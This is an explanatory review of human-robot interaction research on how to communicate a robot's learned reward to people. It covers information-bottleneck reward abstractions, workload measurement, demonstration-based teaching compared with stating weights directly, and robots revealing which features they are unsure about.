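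Research on language gave Sanneman and colleagues reason to expect people to cope well with such groups. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) lists studies that apply the bottleneck to words for colours and persons, to words such as "this" and "that", and to grammatical tense. A language that distinguishes "crimson" from "red" conveys more information about a colour but has more words. Sanneman and colleagues cite evidence that real vocabularies are close to the best possible compromise between the two. This support is indirect, because people spend years learning colour words, whereas a robot's teacher sees the groups for the first time.

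Taken literally, the formula doesn't work for the four squares. All their rewards differ, so every bit about the square is also a bit about the reward. The sensible pairs and the mismatched pairs each keep 1 bit and score 1 − β, while the full list scores 2 − 2β and the single group scores 0. The full list therefore scores highest when β is below 1, and the single group scores highest when β is above 1. No value of β favors the sensible pairs, because the formula treats rewards as labels and ignores how far apart they are.

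In the 2023 preprint, Sanneman and colleagues note that informativeness doesn't account for some errors being worse than others, and give this as a reason for judging abstractions by distortion. Studies of colour words avoid the problem by treating each colour's meaning as a bell curve centred on that colour, so similar colours overlap. Another option is to minimise D + λI(X;Z), where D is the distortion and λ is the weight on each bit. For the four squares, the full list is best when λ is below 0.01, the three groups between 0.01 and 0.04, the sensible pairs between 0.04 and about 0.72, and the single group above that. The sensible pairs are best over such a wide range that a designer hardly needs to know the exact value of λ.

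Several algorithms can find the groups. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026), which uses them for causal inference, describes an agglomerative version that starts with every item separate and repeatedly merges whichever two groups lose the least information when combined. With squared error as the loss, it would merge 1.0 and 0.8 first, adding 0.005 to the distortion, and then −0.6 and −1.0, adding 0.02. The last merger would add 0.7225, which is a clear reason to stop at two groups. A sequential version fixes the number of groups and moves one item at a time to the group where it loses the least information. Sanneman and colleagues used existing software for a deterministic version, which assigns each item wholly to one group.

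### The grid and colour experiments

In the grid experiment, people saw a 5×5 map of rewards and looked for the best nine-square route from start to goal. In one map, the "Manhattan grid", the best square was worth 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. The other map had a random reward between −1 and 1 in every square.

The colour experiment used 122 colours. In its smooth version, a colour's reward was the amount of blue in it, from 0 to 1. The discontinuous version divided the amounts of blue into eight bands with unrelated rewards, so a colour with 0.124 of blue was worth 0.5 and one with 0.126 was worth −0.5. Participants used what they had learned to plan a route for collecting coloured samples.

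Sanneman and colleagues could not have separated the effects of complexity and distortion using good abstractions alone, because a finer abstraction has both more bits and less error. They therefore added abstractions built for the wrong reward. On the grids, some grouped squares by column or row, into strips unrelated to the real values. Some colour abstractions grouped colours by their redness. One of these had two groups whose average blue values were 0.43 and 0.47, so knowing a colour's group gave almost no information about its reward. Each reward had 15 abstractions, three kinds at five levels of detail, with one to eight regions each.

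People took part online with no time limit. Fifty-one completed the grid survey and 47 completed the colour survey. The researchers excluded six from the grid survey and two from the colour survey for failed attention checks or incomplete answers. This left 45 in each experiment, or about three per abstraction for each reward. Every participant saw one abstraction of the smooth reward and one of the discontinuous reward. After each, they did the feature-ranking and best-demonstration tests and answered the NASA-TLX questions.

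The table shows Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls as another rises.

| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Smooth grid | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
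| Colours, discontinuous | −0.40 | weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

All the other correlations in the table are significant at p < 0.001. On the grids, the more the map distorted the reward, the less well people understood it, both in ranking squares and in choosing a route.

A correlation of −0.97 is unusually strong for human answers, partly because of the test's design. The map stayed in view, so people could copy its groups into their rankings, and a coarse map leaves many squares tied. If ties don't count as comparisons, someone who reads the four-square maps without a mistake and ranks the squares from highest to lowest reward scores 1 with the full list, but still only 0.67 with the sensible pairs, 0.43 with the mismatched pairs and 0 with the single group. The result is therefore good evidence that people can read the information in a map, but weaker evidence about what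 they would remember while guiding a robot.

The scores were also low, with a fitted feature-ranking score of only 0.35 out of a possible 1 for an undistorted grid. Someone who ranked 25 squares with different rewards in random order would average about 0.33 under the published formula. The question may have confused people. It asked them to rank squares by importance, and the sample answer put squares worth 1.0 and −1.0 in joint first place. A participant who ranked squares from best to worst would have lost marks despite understanding the map.

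The workload results are less consistent. Workload clearly rose with complexity on the random grid but not on the smooth one. The difference may be due to chance, because with 45 people a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.5. It may also come from the shape of the regions. A map split into two compact halves has the same complexity, 1 bit, as a map split into two groups scattered like the squares of a chessboard, but the scattered groups are harder to take in. Grouping a random grid by reward produces more scatter, so each extra group may add more work there.

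The p-values for colours match a one-sided test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A correlation of 0.24 among 45 people should have nearly the same p-value as one of 0.23, but the reported values are 0.06 and 0.13. Two-sided tests would give the colour results p-values of roughly 0.11 and 0.24, so taken separately they provide little support for a link between complexity and workload.

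### Why the colour routes did not follow the prediction

On the colour task, distortion was not reliably related to the quality of people's routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that guessing worked too well, since some participants found the best route even with a completely uninformative abstraction. There are at most 70 possible nine-square routes, and many share most of their squares, so a guess can easily score well.

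They also point to the display. On the grids, the heat map of rewards covered the same squares that people had to cross. On the colour task, people had to look up the value of each sample's colour on a separate chart and then return to the route. A detailed abstraction meant more looking up, which could cancel out the benefit of its accuracy. The mug robot's teacher would have a similar problem with a chart of weights beside the table. A projection onto the table could instead mark good and bad positions where the arm has to move.

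### The combined results

Sanneman and colleagues then combined each person's two sets of answers in *mixed-effects models*, each of which fits one line to everyone's scores, with a separate baseline for each person. In the lines below, D is distortion and C is complexity in bits.

| Measure | Grids | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ranking | 0.35 − 0.92D | 0.34 − 0.70D |
| Best demonstration | 1.02 − 2.19D | 0.73 − 1.11D (p = 0.12) |
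| Workload | 79.80 + 33.50C | 156.23 + 39.43C |

All three grid slopes are significant at p < 0.001. For colours, the feature-ranking and workload slopes are significant at p < 0.05. Raising a grid's distortion from 0 to 0.2 lowers the predicted best-demonstration score from about 1 to 0.58.

These models are the best evidence that complexity raises workload, since three of the four separate correlations were not significant. They also show that much of the workload came from something other than complexity. On the grids, the predicted workload is 79.80 even for a single uninformative region, which has zero bits, and a 2-bit map adds only 67 points.

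### Choosing an explanation under a workload cap

Sanneman and colleagues propose setting the highest workload a person should have, finding the corresponding complexity, and choosing the least distorted abstraction at that complexity. Using this method first requires knowing how to interpret a workload value such as 79.80.

The workload score appears to run from 0 to 600, although Sanneman and colleagues don't state the scale. The survey offered 21 options for each of six items. If the options stood for 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 100, the items would add up to a maximum of 600. The individual scores fit this range, with one plot's axis reaching 500. The fitted score for colours is already 156 at zero complexity, which is too high for an average on the usual 0 to 100 scale. It is also too high for a total of six items scored from 1 to 21, which could not exceed 126.

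Dividing by six converts the scores to the usual scale. Predicted workload on the grids rises from 13 with no information to 27 with 2.5 bits, or 5.6 points per bit. These figures are believable for a short task. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a study of a robot that helps people find their medication, reports average workloads of 20.24 and 13.89 out of 100.

Suppose a designer caps workload at 20 out of 100, which is 120 on the survey's scale. The grid line allows (120 − 79.80)/33.50 = 1.2 bits. Applying the line to the four-square map is only an illustration, because the real maps had 25 squares.

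| Groups | Complexity (bits) | Distortion | Predicted workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every square listed | 2 | 0 | 24.5 |
| 1.0 with 0.8, the others alone | 1.5 | 0.005 | 21.7 |
| 1.0 with 0.8, −0.6 with −1.0 | 1 | 0.025 | 18.9 |
| 1.0 with −0.6, 0.8 with −1.0 | 1 | 0.725 | 18.9 |
| all four together | 0 | 0.7475 | 13.3 |

The cap rules out the full list and the three groups. Of the remaining explanations, the sensible pairs have the lowest distortion, so the designer would choose them. A designer who forgot to convert the units and put 20 into the formula would get a negative number of bits and conclude that no explanation was acceptable.

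The same cap can't be used for another task. On the colour line, even an empty explanation has a predicted workload of 26 out of 100, so no explanation would meet the cap. A cap of 120 on the 600-point scale also allows almost no information for someone who rates everything 40 points above average, although that person may simply use the scale differently. A cap on the increase over each person's baseline would avoid both problems. The prediction is also an average, so if it is just under the cap, nearly half of the users may still exceed it.

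The linear relationship between complexity and workload may not hold for very simple explanations. Sanneman and colleagues warn that an explanation can become so simple that it is harder to interpret, in which case removing more detail would raise workload. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) similarly notes that a short message may be obscure and a longer one easier to follow. Zero complexity also does not represent having no explanation. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do*, adding an explanation in the form of rules lowered mental demand from 64.1 to 59.4, even though it gave people more to read.

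The cap may also depend on who sets it. Sanneman and colleagues point out that engineers may prefer detailed explanations that their readers find too demanding. A supervisor who wants errors caught and a teacher who wants to finish the shift could reasonably choose different caps.

### What squared error leaves out

Distortion counts every error in the reward, including errors that would never change a decision. Suppose a person has to predict which one of the four squares a robot will visit. With the sensible pairs, the person knows only that the robot will choose the square worth 1.0 or the one worth 0.8, and guessing between them loses 0.1 on average. Putting the best square in one group and the other three in another would make the choice obvious. This abstraction takes 0.81 bits, so it is simpler than the pairs, and it leads to no mistakes, but its distortion is 0.447, about 18 times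 that of the pairs.

*Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) formalizes this idea by measuring compression loss as the regret from acting on compressed information. To avoid any regret, a summary only has to separate situations that call for different actions. That suits a person with one decision to make. It is riskier for a teacher checking what a robot has learned, because a difference that doesn't affect today's choice may matter when somebody moves the laptop.

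Minimizing average error can also hide important differences in rare situations. Suppose the robot visits the −1.0 square 1 per cent of the time and each of the others 33 per cent of the time. Merging the two low squares now adds only 0.0016 to the average error, compared with 0.0066 for merging the two high ones, so the explanation first loses the difference between a bad square and the worst one. A designer could prevent this by giving dangerous states extra weight, but only if someone knows which states are dangerous.

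The distortion also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling all four rewards quadruples the distortion without changing what the robot does. In these experiments every reward lay between −1 and 1, so designers can't apply the fitted slopes to a robot whose rewards use a different scale.

Even so, grouping by reward can expose an error that grouping by feature hides. Averaging the mug robot's weights for the person and the laptop gave 0.25, which hid the missing laptop weight. The robot values its three halfway routes at 8.2 over the keyboard, 7.9 in the middle and 5.9 close to the person, so the best split into two groups by value puts the keyboard and middle routes together. Under the teacher's own weights, the values are 8.5 over the keyboard, 9.4 in the middle and 8.6 close to the person, so the middle route should be in its own group. The teacher can see that something is wrong,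 but not that the laptop weight is the cause.

### Larger rewards and unknown rewards

The experiments used the true reward to build the abstractions. Needing the reward function is less of a restriction for a robot that explains its own learned reward, since its software already contains that function. The requirement is harder to meet for an outsider who can only observe the robot, or for a designer who wants an abstraction of what a user values. Sanneman and colleagues add that users may care about different features, and that their framework alone isn't enough to determine which to keep.

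Sanneman and colleagues also expect standard exact methods to slow down considerably as a grid grows, and recommend approximate ones. Four squares can be grouped in 15 ways, and 25 squares in more than four quintillion, though algorithms don't check them all. If each of the mug robot's four features took just 11 values, there would be 14,641 states to sort.

The problem is easier when a designer fixes the number of groups and cares only about squared error. The best groups then never overlap in value, so a computer can sort the rewards and look for the best places to cut. There are 346,104 ways to cut 25 sorted rewards into eight groups, and a laptop can check them all in seconds. Describing the resulting groups is harder, because states with equal rewards may have nothing else in common.

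### Groups made by people and by computers

Hand-made groups can have familiar names such as "breakable things", but the bottleneck produces unnamed regions and average values. However, the bottleneck needs no designer for each new task, and it measures how much each simplification distorts the reward. Hand-made groups also combine related features, whereas the bottleneck experiments grouped squares and colours with similar rewards.

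The FAccT experiments included no hand-made abstractions, so they don't show whether the automatic ones are as good as those in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. A fair comparison would test people on the same robot using both kinds of abstraction at the same complexity. Sanneman found that abstractions have to suit their setting and user, so a person should at least check and name the groups that a computer suggests.

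No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats the bottleneck experiments with a robot's reward. The closest successor, *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026), tests simplified explanations of logical rules. Just under 100 people learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from two explained examples of each, then judged six new cases without seeing any explanation. This is a harder test than reading values off a visible map.

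The researchers simplified the explanations in two ways. *Clustering* merged details that led to the same conclusion, so "water" and "mud" became "water or mud". *Removal* deleted details that made no difference in any of the cases, such as spiky leaves when every flower had them. In bottleneck terms, clustering lowers complexity without adding distortion. Removing a detail that every case shares changes neither measure, because the detail carries no information, but it leaves people less to read. For the mug robot, uprightness adds 6.0 to each of the three routes, so a designer could remove it without changing the choice between them. The removal would mislead people if a route required the arm to tilt the mug.

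People who saw clustered explanations classified new cases more accurately than those who saw the full ones (p = 0.009), even though the clusters had no names. People whose explanations were simplified by both clustering and removal were also more accurate (p = 0.016) and answered faster (p = 0.018). Saribatur and colleagues credit removal for the speed, which is plausible because clustering alone did not make people faster. However, they report no significant gain in speed for removal alone, which only 15 people saw. The overall effect on accuracy only just reached significance (p = 0.049). Participants did not feel more confident with the simpler explanations or rate them as more useful, so ratings alone would not have shown designers the benefit.

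Other recent studies also find that detail can add to users' workload, but they suggest that the amount of information isn't the only thing that matters. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that in breast cancer care, the most complex explanations increased mental demand, while concise and visually clear ones showed the most promise for reducing it. *Engaging with AI* (2025) calculates an "explanation information load" for six kinds of decision support. Questions that prompted users to reflect had the highest load, at 1.965, and did not significantly improve performance. Asking users for feedback had a load of only 1.204, but it did not significantly improve performance either. The researchers conclude that people also need to see some of the system's reasoning.

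*Synthetic TLX* (2026) proposes using simulated agents to forecast NASA-TLX ratings, which could let designers compare abstractions before recruiting participants. Some of its test tasks are harder because they contain more information or change as people work. In another, a chatbot restates the user's request and summarises a file that the user can already see. The added text conveys nothing new, so the amount of information in bits would not change, but people still have to read it.

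## Does watching the robot behave work as well as being told its reward?

Even with a short list of reward weights, users still have to work out how the robot will behave. If they watch a demonstration instead, they have to infer the weights from what the robot does. People have some practice at both. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) cites research suggesting that people infer the rewards behind behaviour in much the way inverse reinforcement learning does, and that they can often plan a roughly optimal route once they know the reward.

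### How a route rules out weights

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) explains how a viewer can infer a robot's reward from its behavior, using a robot that delivers packages across a grid. The robot loses 1 point for every action and 3 for passing through mud. In one demonstration, it takes a two-action detour around a patch of mud. A viewer who compares this with the direct route can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions.

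In general, a demonstration by a robot that plans perfectly shows that its route is at least as good as any alternative:

w·(μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here μ is the list of feature totals along a route. The detour has one fewer mud crossing and two more actions than the direct route, so −w_mud + 2w_action ≥ 0. With w_action at −1, the mud weight must be −2 or lower. Each alternative the viewer thinks of adds another inequality, and only the weights that satisfy all of them remain possible.

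The next demonstration gives a lower bound on the mud weight. More mud now makes the detour four actions longer than the direct route. The robot drives straight through because crossing the mud reduces its reward by 3, while the detour would reduce it by 4. The viewer can now tell that the weight is between −4 and −2, but not that it is −3. The exact value hardly matters for many predictions. A detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so any weight in that range leads to the same choice between one mud crossing and a detour.

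The mug robot could use the same method to narrow the range of possible laptop weights, which its swing over the keyboard left at 0 to 0.125. Suppose it picked a scene where the swing still brought the mug 0.4 closer to the laptop but took it only 0.01 further from the person. The extra distance from the person would add only 0.005 to the reward, so the robot would make the swing only if the laptop weight was below 0.0125. A teacher who saw the robot carry coffee over the keyboard for such a small gain would have good reason to suspect that the laptop weight was zero.

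### Choosing demonstrations for a person

To pick a useful scene, the robot must estimate what the viewer already believes. Huang and colleagues (2019) chose examples that would help people anticipate a robot's behaviour in new situations. Their model of the viewer, as Lee and colleagues describe it, starts with a fixed set of candidate rewards and updates their probabilities after each demonstration.

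Suppose, for example, that the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5, and the viewer judges routes by the paired-comparison formula with β set to 1. After the viewer sees the two-action detour, the probabilities are 14, 37 and 49 per cent, so the viewer leans towards 5. After the drive through the mud instead, they are 24, 51 and 24 per cent. A robot with this model of the viewer can do this calculation for every possible demonstration and choose the ones that favour the correct penalty.

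A fixed set can't represent a viewer whose belief isn't in it. Lee and colleagues therefore use a *particle filter*, a large collection of possible beliefs that the software reweights and redraws as evidence comes in. The robot samples a few of these beliefs, works out what a person holding each one would expect it to do (the *counterfactual*), and looks for a scene where its real behaviour differs.

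The most informative demonstration for an algorithm can be a poor one for a person. In the first user study in this line of work, the demonstrations with the most information produced the worst learning, and people rated them the least informative. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then chose demonstrations by comparing them with what people would likely expect the robot to do. This improved performance on difficult tests but reduced it on easy ones. The researchers later suspected the sequence of demonstrations had moved too quickly past the early ideas.

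Their remedy was a set of step-by-step lessons. Each lesson covers one part of the reward, such as the limits on the penalty for mud. After a few demonstrations, the person predicts the robot's route in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the person sees the correct route and another demonstration, then takes further tests until they get one right.

The 2024 experiment compared three groups of 68 people. When they later predicted the robot's routes, those who had only watched demonstrations had an average regret of 0.42. Those who took the full lessons averaged 0.24, which is 43 per cent lower. All groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, so the gain didn't come simply from more material. But it came mostly from the harder of two tasks, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how many routes they predicted perfectly.

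The lessons taught people less about the weights. When Lee and colleagues asked participants to guess them, only 40 of 68 people got the signs right in the easier task and 37 of 68 in the harder one, even after the full lessons. Many people could therefore predict the robot's routes fairly well without knowing whether a feature raised or lowered its reward.

### Weights, lessons or both

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), compared these lessons with stating the weights directly. The same group published a journal article, *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni), in December 2025. The figures below are from the thesis.

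The thesis reports on 204 people in three equal groups. One group saw the weights as a bar graph with numbers, and the numbers stayed on screen during the tests. Another took the full lessons without the numbers, and the third had both. Everyone knew which features counted, but coloured shapes replaced mud and batteries so that people couldn't guess the weights from common sense. Participants then predicted the robot's route in six new layouts for each of two tasks.

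In the delivery task, the robot gained 3.5 for recharging, but lost 3 for mud and 1 for each action. In the skateboard task, it lost 1 for each action, but got back 0.825 for each move with the skateboard and 0.4875 for each move along a marked path.

| Measure | Task | Weights only | Lessons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret per prediction (lower is better) | Delivery | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
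| | Skateboard | 1.07 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Ease of learning (1 to 5) | Delivery | 3.82 | 3.69 | 3.57 |
| | Skateboard | 3.69 | 2.82 | 2.87 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) | Delivery | 4.15 | 4.02 | 4.35 |
| | Skateboard | 4.28 | 3.29 | 4.03 |

In the skateboard task, people who saw only the weights lost more than three times as much reward as people who had the lessons, with or without the weights (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). In the delivery task, they did significantly worse than people who had both (p = 0.005), but not significantly worse than people who had only the lessons (p = 0.08). Adding the weights to the lessons didn't significantly reduce regret.

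The skateboard weights are hard to use because the robot has to plan well ahead. Suppose the goal is six steps away, so walking there carries a penalty of 6. If the skateboard is three steps from the robot and five from the goal, fetching it adds 3, picking it up adds 1 and riding adds 5 × 0.175, for a total penalty of 4.875. If it is five steps from both, the total is 6.875 and the robot should walk. A person who knows all three weights must still repeat this sum for every plausible route. Lee and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2022 and expected it to be worse with many features or with ones that are hard to define, such as a driver's aggressiveness.

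Both tasks had three features, so reward complexity can't explain why the weights were so much less useful in one of them. Lee suggests that designers should also consider how strongly the features interact and how fine the trade-offs are. In the skateboard task, for example, routes could differ by a fraction of a point.

The raw regret figures exaggerate the difference between the tasks. Lee rescaled each set of weights to the same overall length, so an ordinary step reduces the reward by about 0.21 in the delivery task and 0.72 in the skateboard task. When regret is converted to steps, people with only the weights lost about 1.2 steps per delivery prediction and 1.5 per skateboard prediction, while people with only the lessons lost about 0.8 and 0.5. The lessons still helped more in the skateboard task, but by this measure people with only the lessons predicted the skateboard routes at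 least as well as the delivery routes.

### The price of the lessons

The better predictions took more effort. Lee measured effort with three statements about how frustrating, confusing and taxing the learning was, shown in the table as a combined ease-of-learning score. In the skateboard task, both groups given lessons scored nearly a point lower on ease of learning than the group given only the weights (p < 0.001). The delivery task showed no significant difference. Adding the weights to the lessons didn't make the learning feel noticeably harder.

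These ratings are not equivalent to NASA-TLX, and they don't measure how much people had to do. The median person in the full lessons went through 11 demonstrations and tests for the delivery robot and 22 for the skateboard robot. People in the weights group read an information page and went straight to the ratings and final tests. That difference could matter more to a busy supervisor than a point on a five-point scale.

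People with only the weights also overestimated what they knew. In the skateboard task, they rated their own understanding highest of the three groups but made the worst predictions. They gave these ratings before the tests, so they hadn't yet had a chance to find out how well they could predict. Lee warns that such people may stop learning too early. Their ratings may have been partly right, since they knew the reward but couldn't plan with it.

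The experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of showing from that of telling, because the lessons included corrected practice and the weights group had none. The earlier experiment gives a rough estimate of the effect of demonstrations without practice. People who saw only demonstrations had a regret of 0.21 in the delivery task and 0.62 in the skateboard task, in both cases between the scores for the weights and the full lessons. By these figures, the demonstrations account for about 60 per cent of the lessons' advantage over the weights in the skateboard task.

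That estimate compares people from different experiments, and part of the main result probably does too. The group that took only the lessons has the same averages in both experiments, which suggests that Lee used one set of 68 people twice. The skateboard difference is so large that this reuse is unlikely to explain it, but the marginal delivery result deserves more caution. An experiment that gave the weights group some corrected practice would show how much of the difference comes from the demonstrations.

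### Practising on the robot's mistakes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025; online August 2026) varied the practice and kept the demonstrations the same. In school mathematics, pupils who explain and correct wrong answers tend to remember more later. Narayan tried this method with the delivery robot, here called a taxi, and the skateboard robot.

During practice, 14 people predicted routes in the usual way, and 13 others also wrote down their reasons. Another 12 saw a wrong route, explained the error, then gave the right route and their reasons for it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in the earlier data, such as cutting through mud that the robot would avoid. All 39 people took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second test.

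The type of practice didn't significantly affect regret or how many routes people predicted perfectly, either immediately (p = 0.528) or later (p = 0.873). Ratings of how taxing the learning was didn't differ significantly either (p = 0.352), although Narayan had expected the extra writing to raise cognitive load. People were rating the effort of learning the robot's strategy, so they may not have counted the effort of writing, and some wrote very little.

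Narayan nevertheless concludes that explaining and correcting errors improves retention, because both groups that wrote explanations predicted more routes perfectly on the later test while the control group predicted fewer. The changes did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.590 for perfect routes and 0.234 for regret). Five of the 13 people who only explained their own predictions didn't come back, which could also have shifted that group's average. The result is a reason to run a larger study, which Narayan estimates would need 20 to 40 people per group.

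The written explanations are more informative than the test scores. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 reasoned mainly about features, costs and trade-offs, and only two mainly copied earlier demonstrations. The 15 generally predicted the robot's behavior better than the others did. They may have been more able or more careful, but their answers support the assumption that many people learn from demonstrations by inferring a reward.

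### Why earlier experiments favoured the weights

Lee's result seems to contradict the 2022 experiments, where, as Lee notes, stating the weights worked best in both a waypoint task and a grid world. Those experiments used demonstrations from HIGHLIGHTS, whose clips may not rule out any of the wrong weights a viewer is likely to believe. Lee used demonstrations meant to rule out those weights, then gave viewers tests with corrections.

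The type of test matters too. Sanneman and Shah's tests included questions about which features affect the reward, which someone given the weights can answer by reading them. Lee asked only for routes. The advice on which form of explanation to use therefore depends on which test is closer to the person's job.

Septon and colleagues ran two user studies on how well people can tell what an agent values. Participants saw policy summaries, with or without reward-decomposition bars, made up of scenes chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or by how often the agent encountered them. They had to identify the priorities of four agents that drove on a motorway and three that played Pacman. One driving agent, for example, received 8 for being in the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for speeding up, while another received 1, 5 and 8 for the same things.

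The bars helped people identify the agent's priorities more than the HIGHLIGHTS scenes did, though the scenes also helped in Pacman. Combining the two helped further when agents' preferences differed only slightly. The bars were useful even though people who had them saw only still images, while people without them saw short videos of the agent. The bars don't show the weights, but they show what the agent expects to gain, which seems to have been more useful for identifying priorities than seeing well-chosen behaviour.

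Knowing the rewards may not be enough when the priorities concern teamwork. In *Machine Teaching of Collaborative Policies for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a pilot in which a person and a simulated robot cleared toy ducks and bricks off a table. One group had a score sheet listing what each partner earned for each object, and the other three watched easy, medium or hard demonstrations. The score-sheet group was worst at recognising the team's strategy, and the group that saw easy demonstrations was best. The pilot had only 12 participants, three per group, so this is a hint at most. It fits the skateboard result, though, because a score sheet doesn't show who should pick up what when both partners can reach the same duck.

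### What this means for a teacher

The mug robot's teacher is looking for one wrong weight, which is closer to the task in Septon and colleagues' test, so the list of weights would probably work better. Someone who only has to keep the coffee away from the keyboard needs to know where the arm will go, and would probably learn that faster by watching two or three well-chosen crossings. If the route depended on a long chain of choices, as with the skateboard, the evidence would favour demonstrations with practice even more strongly, provided the person had time for them.

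A teacher could also use both. The weights show which feature to correct, and a crossing shows how much the error matters on this table. Participants who had both in Lee's experiment reported paying more attention than either of the other groups did, and rated individual demonstrations and tests as more helpful than people who had lessons alone. But one of them said of a demonstration, "I already knew to avoid the yellow square". If the teacher has the weights, the robot can skip demonstrations of anything obvious from them and instead demonstrate trade-offs that are hard to calculate.

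Demonstrations can also help after the teacher has made a correction. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a grid world and then judged whether its updated policy was better than the original. Some saw no demonstrations. Others saw both policies in the same setting as before, in random settings, or in settings chosen to show informative differences. Demonstrations in the chosen settings significantly improved people's judgements. For the mug robot, a random crossing might look the same before and after the correction. But with the laptop in the middle of the table, the old policy would carry the coffee over the keyboard, and a properly corrected one would go around it.

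## Is it enough to tell the teacher only what the robot is unsure about?

A targeted explanation names only the features the robot is unsure about. For the mug robot, that is one sentence about the laptop, and it would still be one sentence if the reward had twelve features and only the laptop was in doubt. The teacher has less to read than with a list of weights, and doesn't have to work out from a demonstration what went wrong. However, the teacher then depends on the robot to detect its own mistakes.

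### Supplying only what is missing

*Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) tried an early version of this idea with the roles reversed. The robot knows the true reward of a shared task, but the person might not. When the person makes a bad move, the robot assumes they are reasoning well from an incomplete reward. It models the person separately for each set of reward components they might know, and checks which model best predicts their moves. In a grid with 10 points in one corner and 100 in another, someone who heads for the 10 probably doesn't know about the 100. The robot then simulates how the person would do after learning each missing component, and tells them the one that would help most.

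They tested this with 26 people, who each solved a colour version of Sudoku alongside a robot arm. When someone picked a block that would make the puzzle impossible to finish, the robot warned them before they put it down. Ten people heard only that the move would lead to failure, and eight of their games failed anyway. Ten others also heard which rule the move would break, and two of their games failed. With such small groups, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2 per cent of the time. In the survey, people who had ignored the bare warning wrote that they didn't trust it without a reason.

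The method needs a model for every combination of components, so ten components would require 1,024 models. It also can't detect a reward that the person has imagined.

A robot that is still learning has to reveal its own gaps instead. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, did this through the questions a robot already asks. Suppose a robot knows that it should stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. The question that gains it the most information might compare a low path that stacks the dishes with a high path that doesn't. Anyone who sees that pair will think the robot is also unsure about stacking. A better pair for the viewer would stack the dishes both times and vary only the height. Their robot therefore chooses the question that maximises

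information gained + λ × the viewer's belief in what the robot has actually learned

where λ sets how much the second goal counts.

In a study with ten people, participants rated the robot as learning about equally well from these questions and from purely informative ones, and they found these questions easier to answer. In a second study with ten other people, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants recognised the gap when the questions were chosen to reveal it, but with purely informative questions they were unsure even about the features the robot had learned.

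In the second study, people could also decide when to stop teaching. The robot had usually learned the task after two to four questions. People stopped after about six when the robot's questions showed its progress, but answered all twelve when the questions did not. NASA-TLX would not capture most of this reduction in work. The result also suggests that teachers need to know what the robot has got right to know when they can stop.

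### Finding the badly taught feature

In May 2026, Merker and colleagues had the robot put its uncertainty into words. Their method first filters out features that nobody cares about, because these can look badly taught. A language model, GPT-5.2, assesses whether ignoring each feature would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and rejects the feature if the answer is unclear. In simulation, the filter had to separate the four mug features from the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Removing those four distances also cuts the number of possible sets of neglected features from 256 to 16.

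The robot then measures how much each remaining feature varied across the demonstrations. A teacher who cares about a feature and attends to it will tend to keep it steady, while a neglected feature will drift. For n demonstrations with feature values x₁ to xₙ and average x̄, the variance is

s² = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

The table applies this to five crossings with the mug. All its numbers are invented for the example.

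| Feature | Average value in each crossing | Variance | Typical variance if attended to | Typical variance if neglected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright mug | 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Distance to person | 0.70, 0.74, 0.68, 0.72, 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Distance to laptop | 0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Height above table | 0.25, 0.35, 0.30, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.00625 | 0.005 | 0.02 |

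The laptop distances average 0.5. Their squared differences from that average add up to 0.24, and dividing by 4 gives 0.06.

A variance of 0.06 is hard to interpret by itself, because some features vary more than others. Merker and colleagues therefore simulated teachers who attended to every possible combination of features, and recorded how much each feature varied with and without attention. The variances roughly followed a chi-squared distribution, a standard distribution for variances, so the robot can calculate how probable an observed variance is in each case. With the typical values in the table, the laptop's variance is about 590 times as probable if the teacher neglected the laptop as if the teacher attended to it. The evidence for height is weaker, since its variance is only about 2.5 times as probable if the teacher attended to it as if the teacher neglected it.

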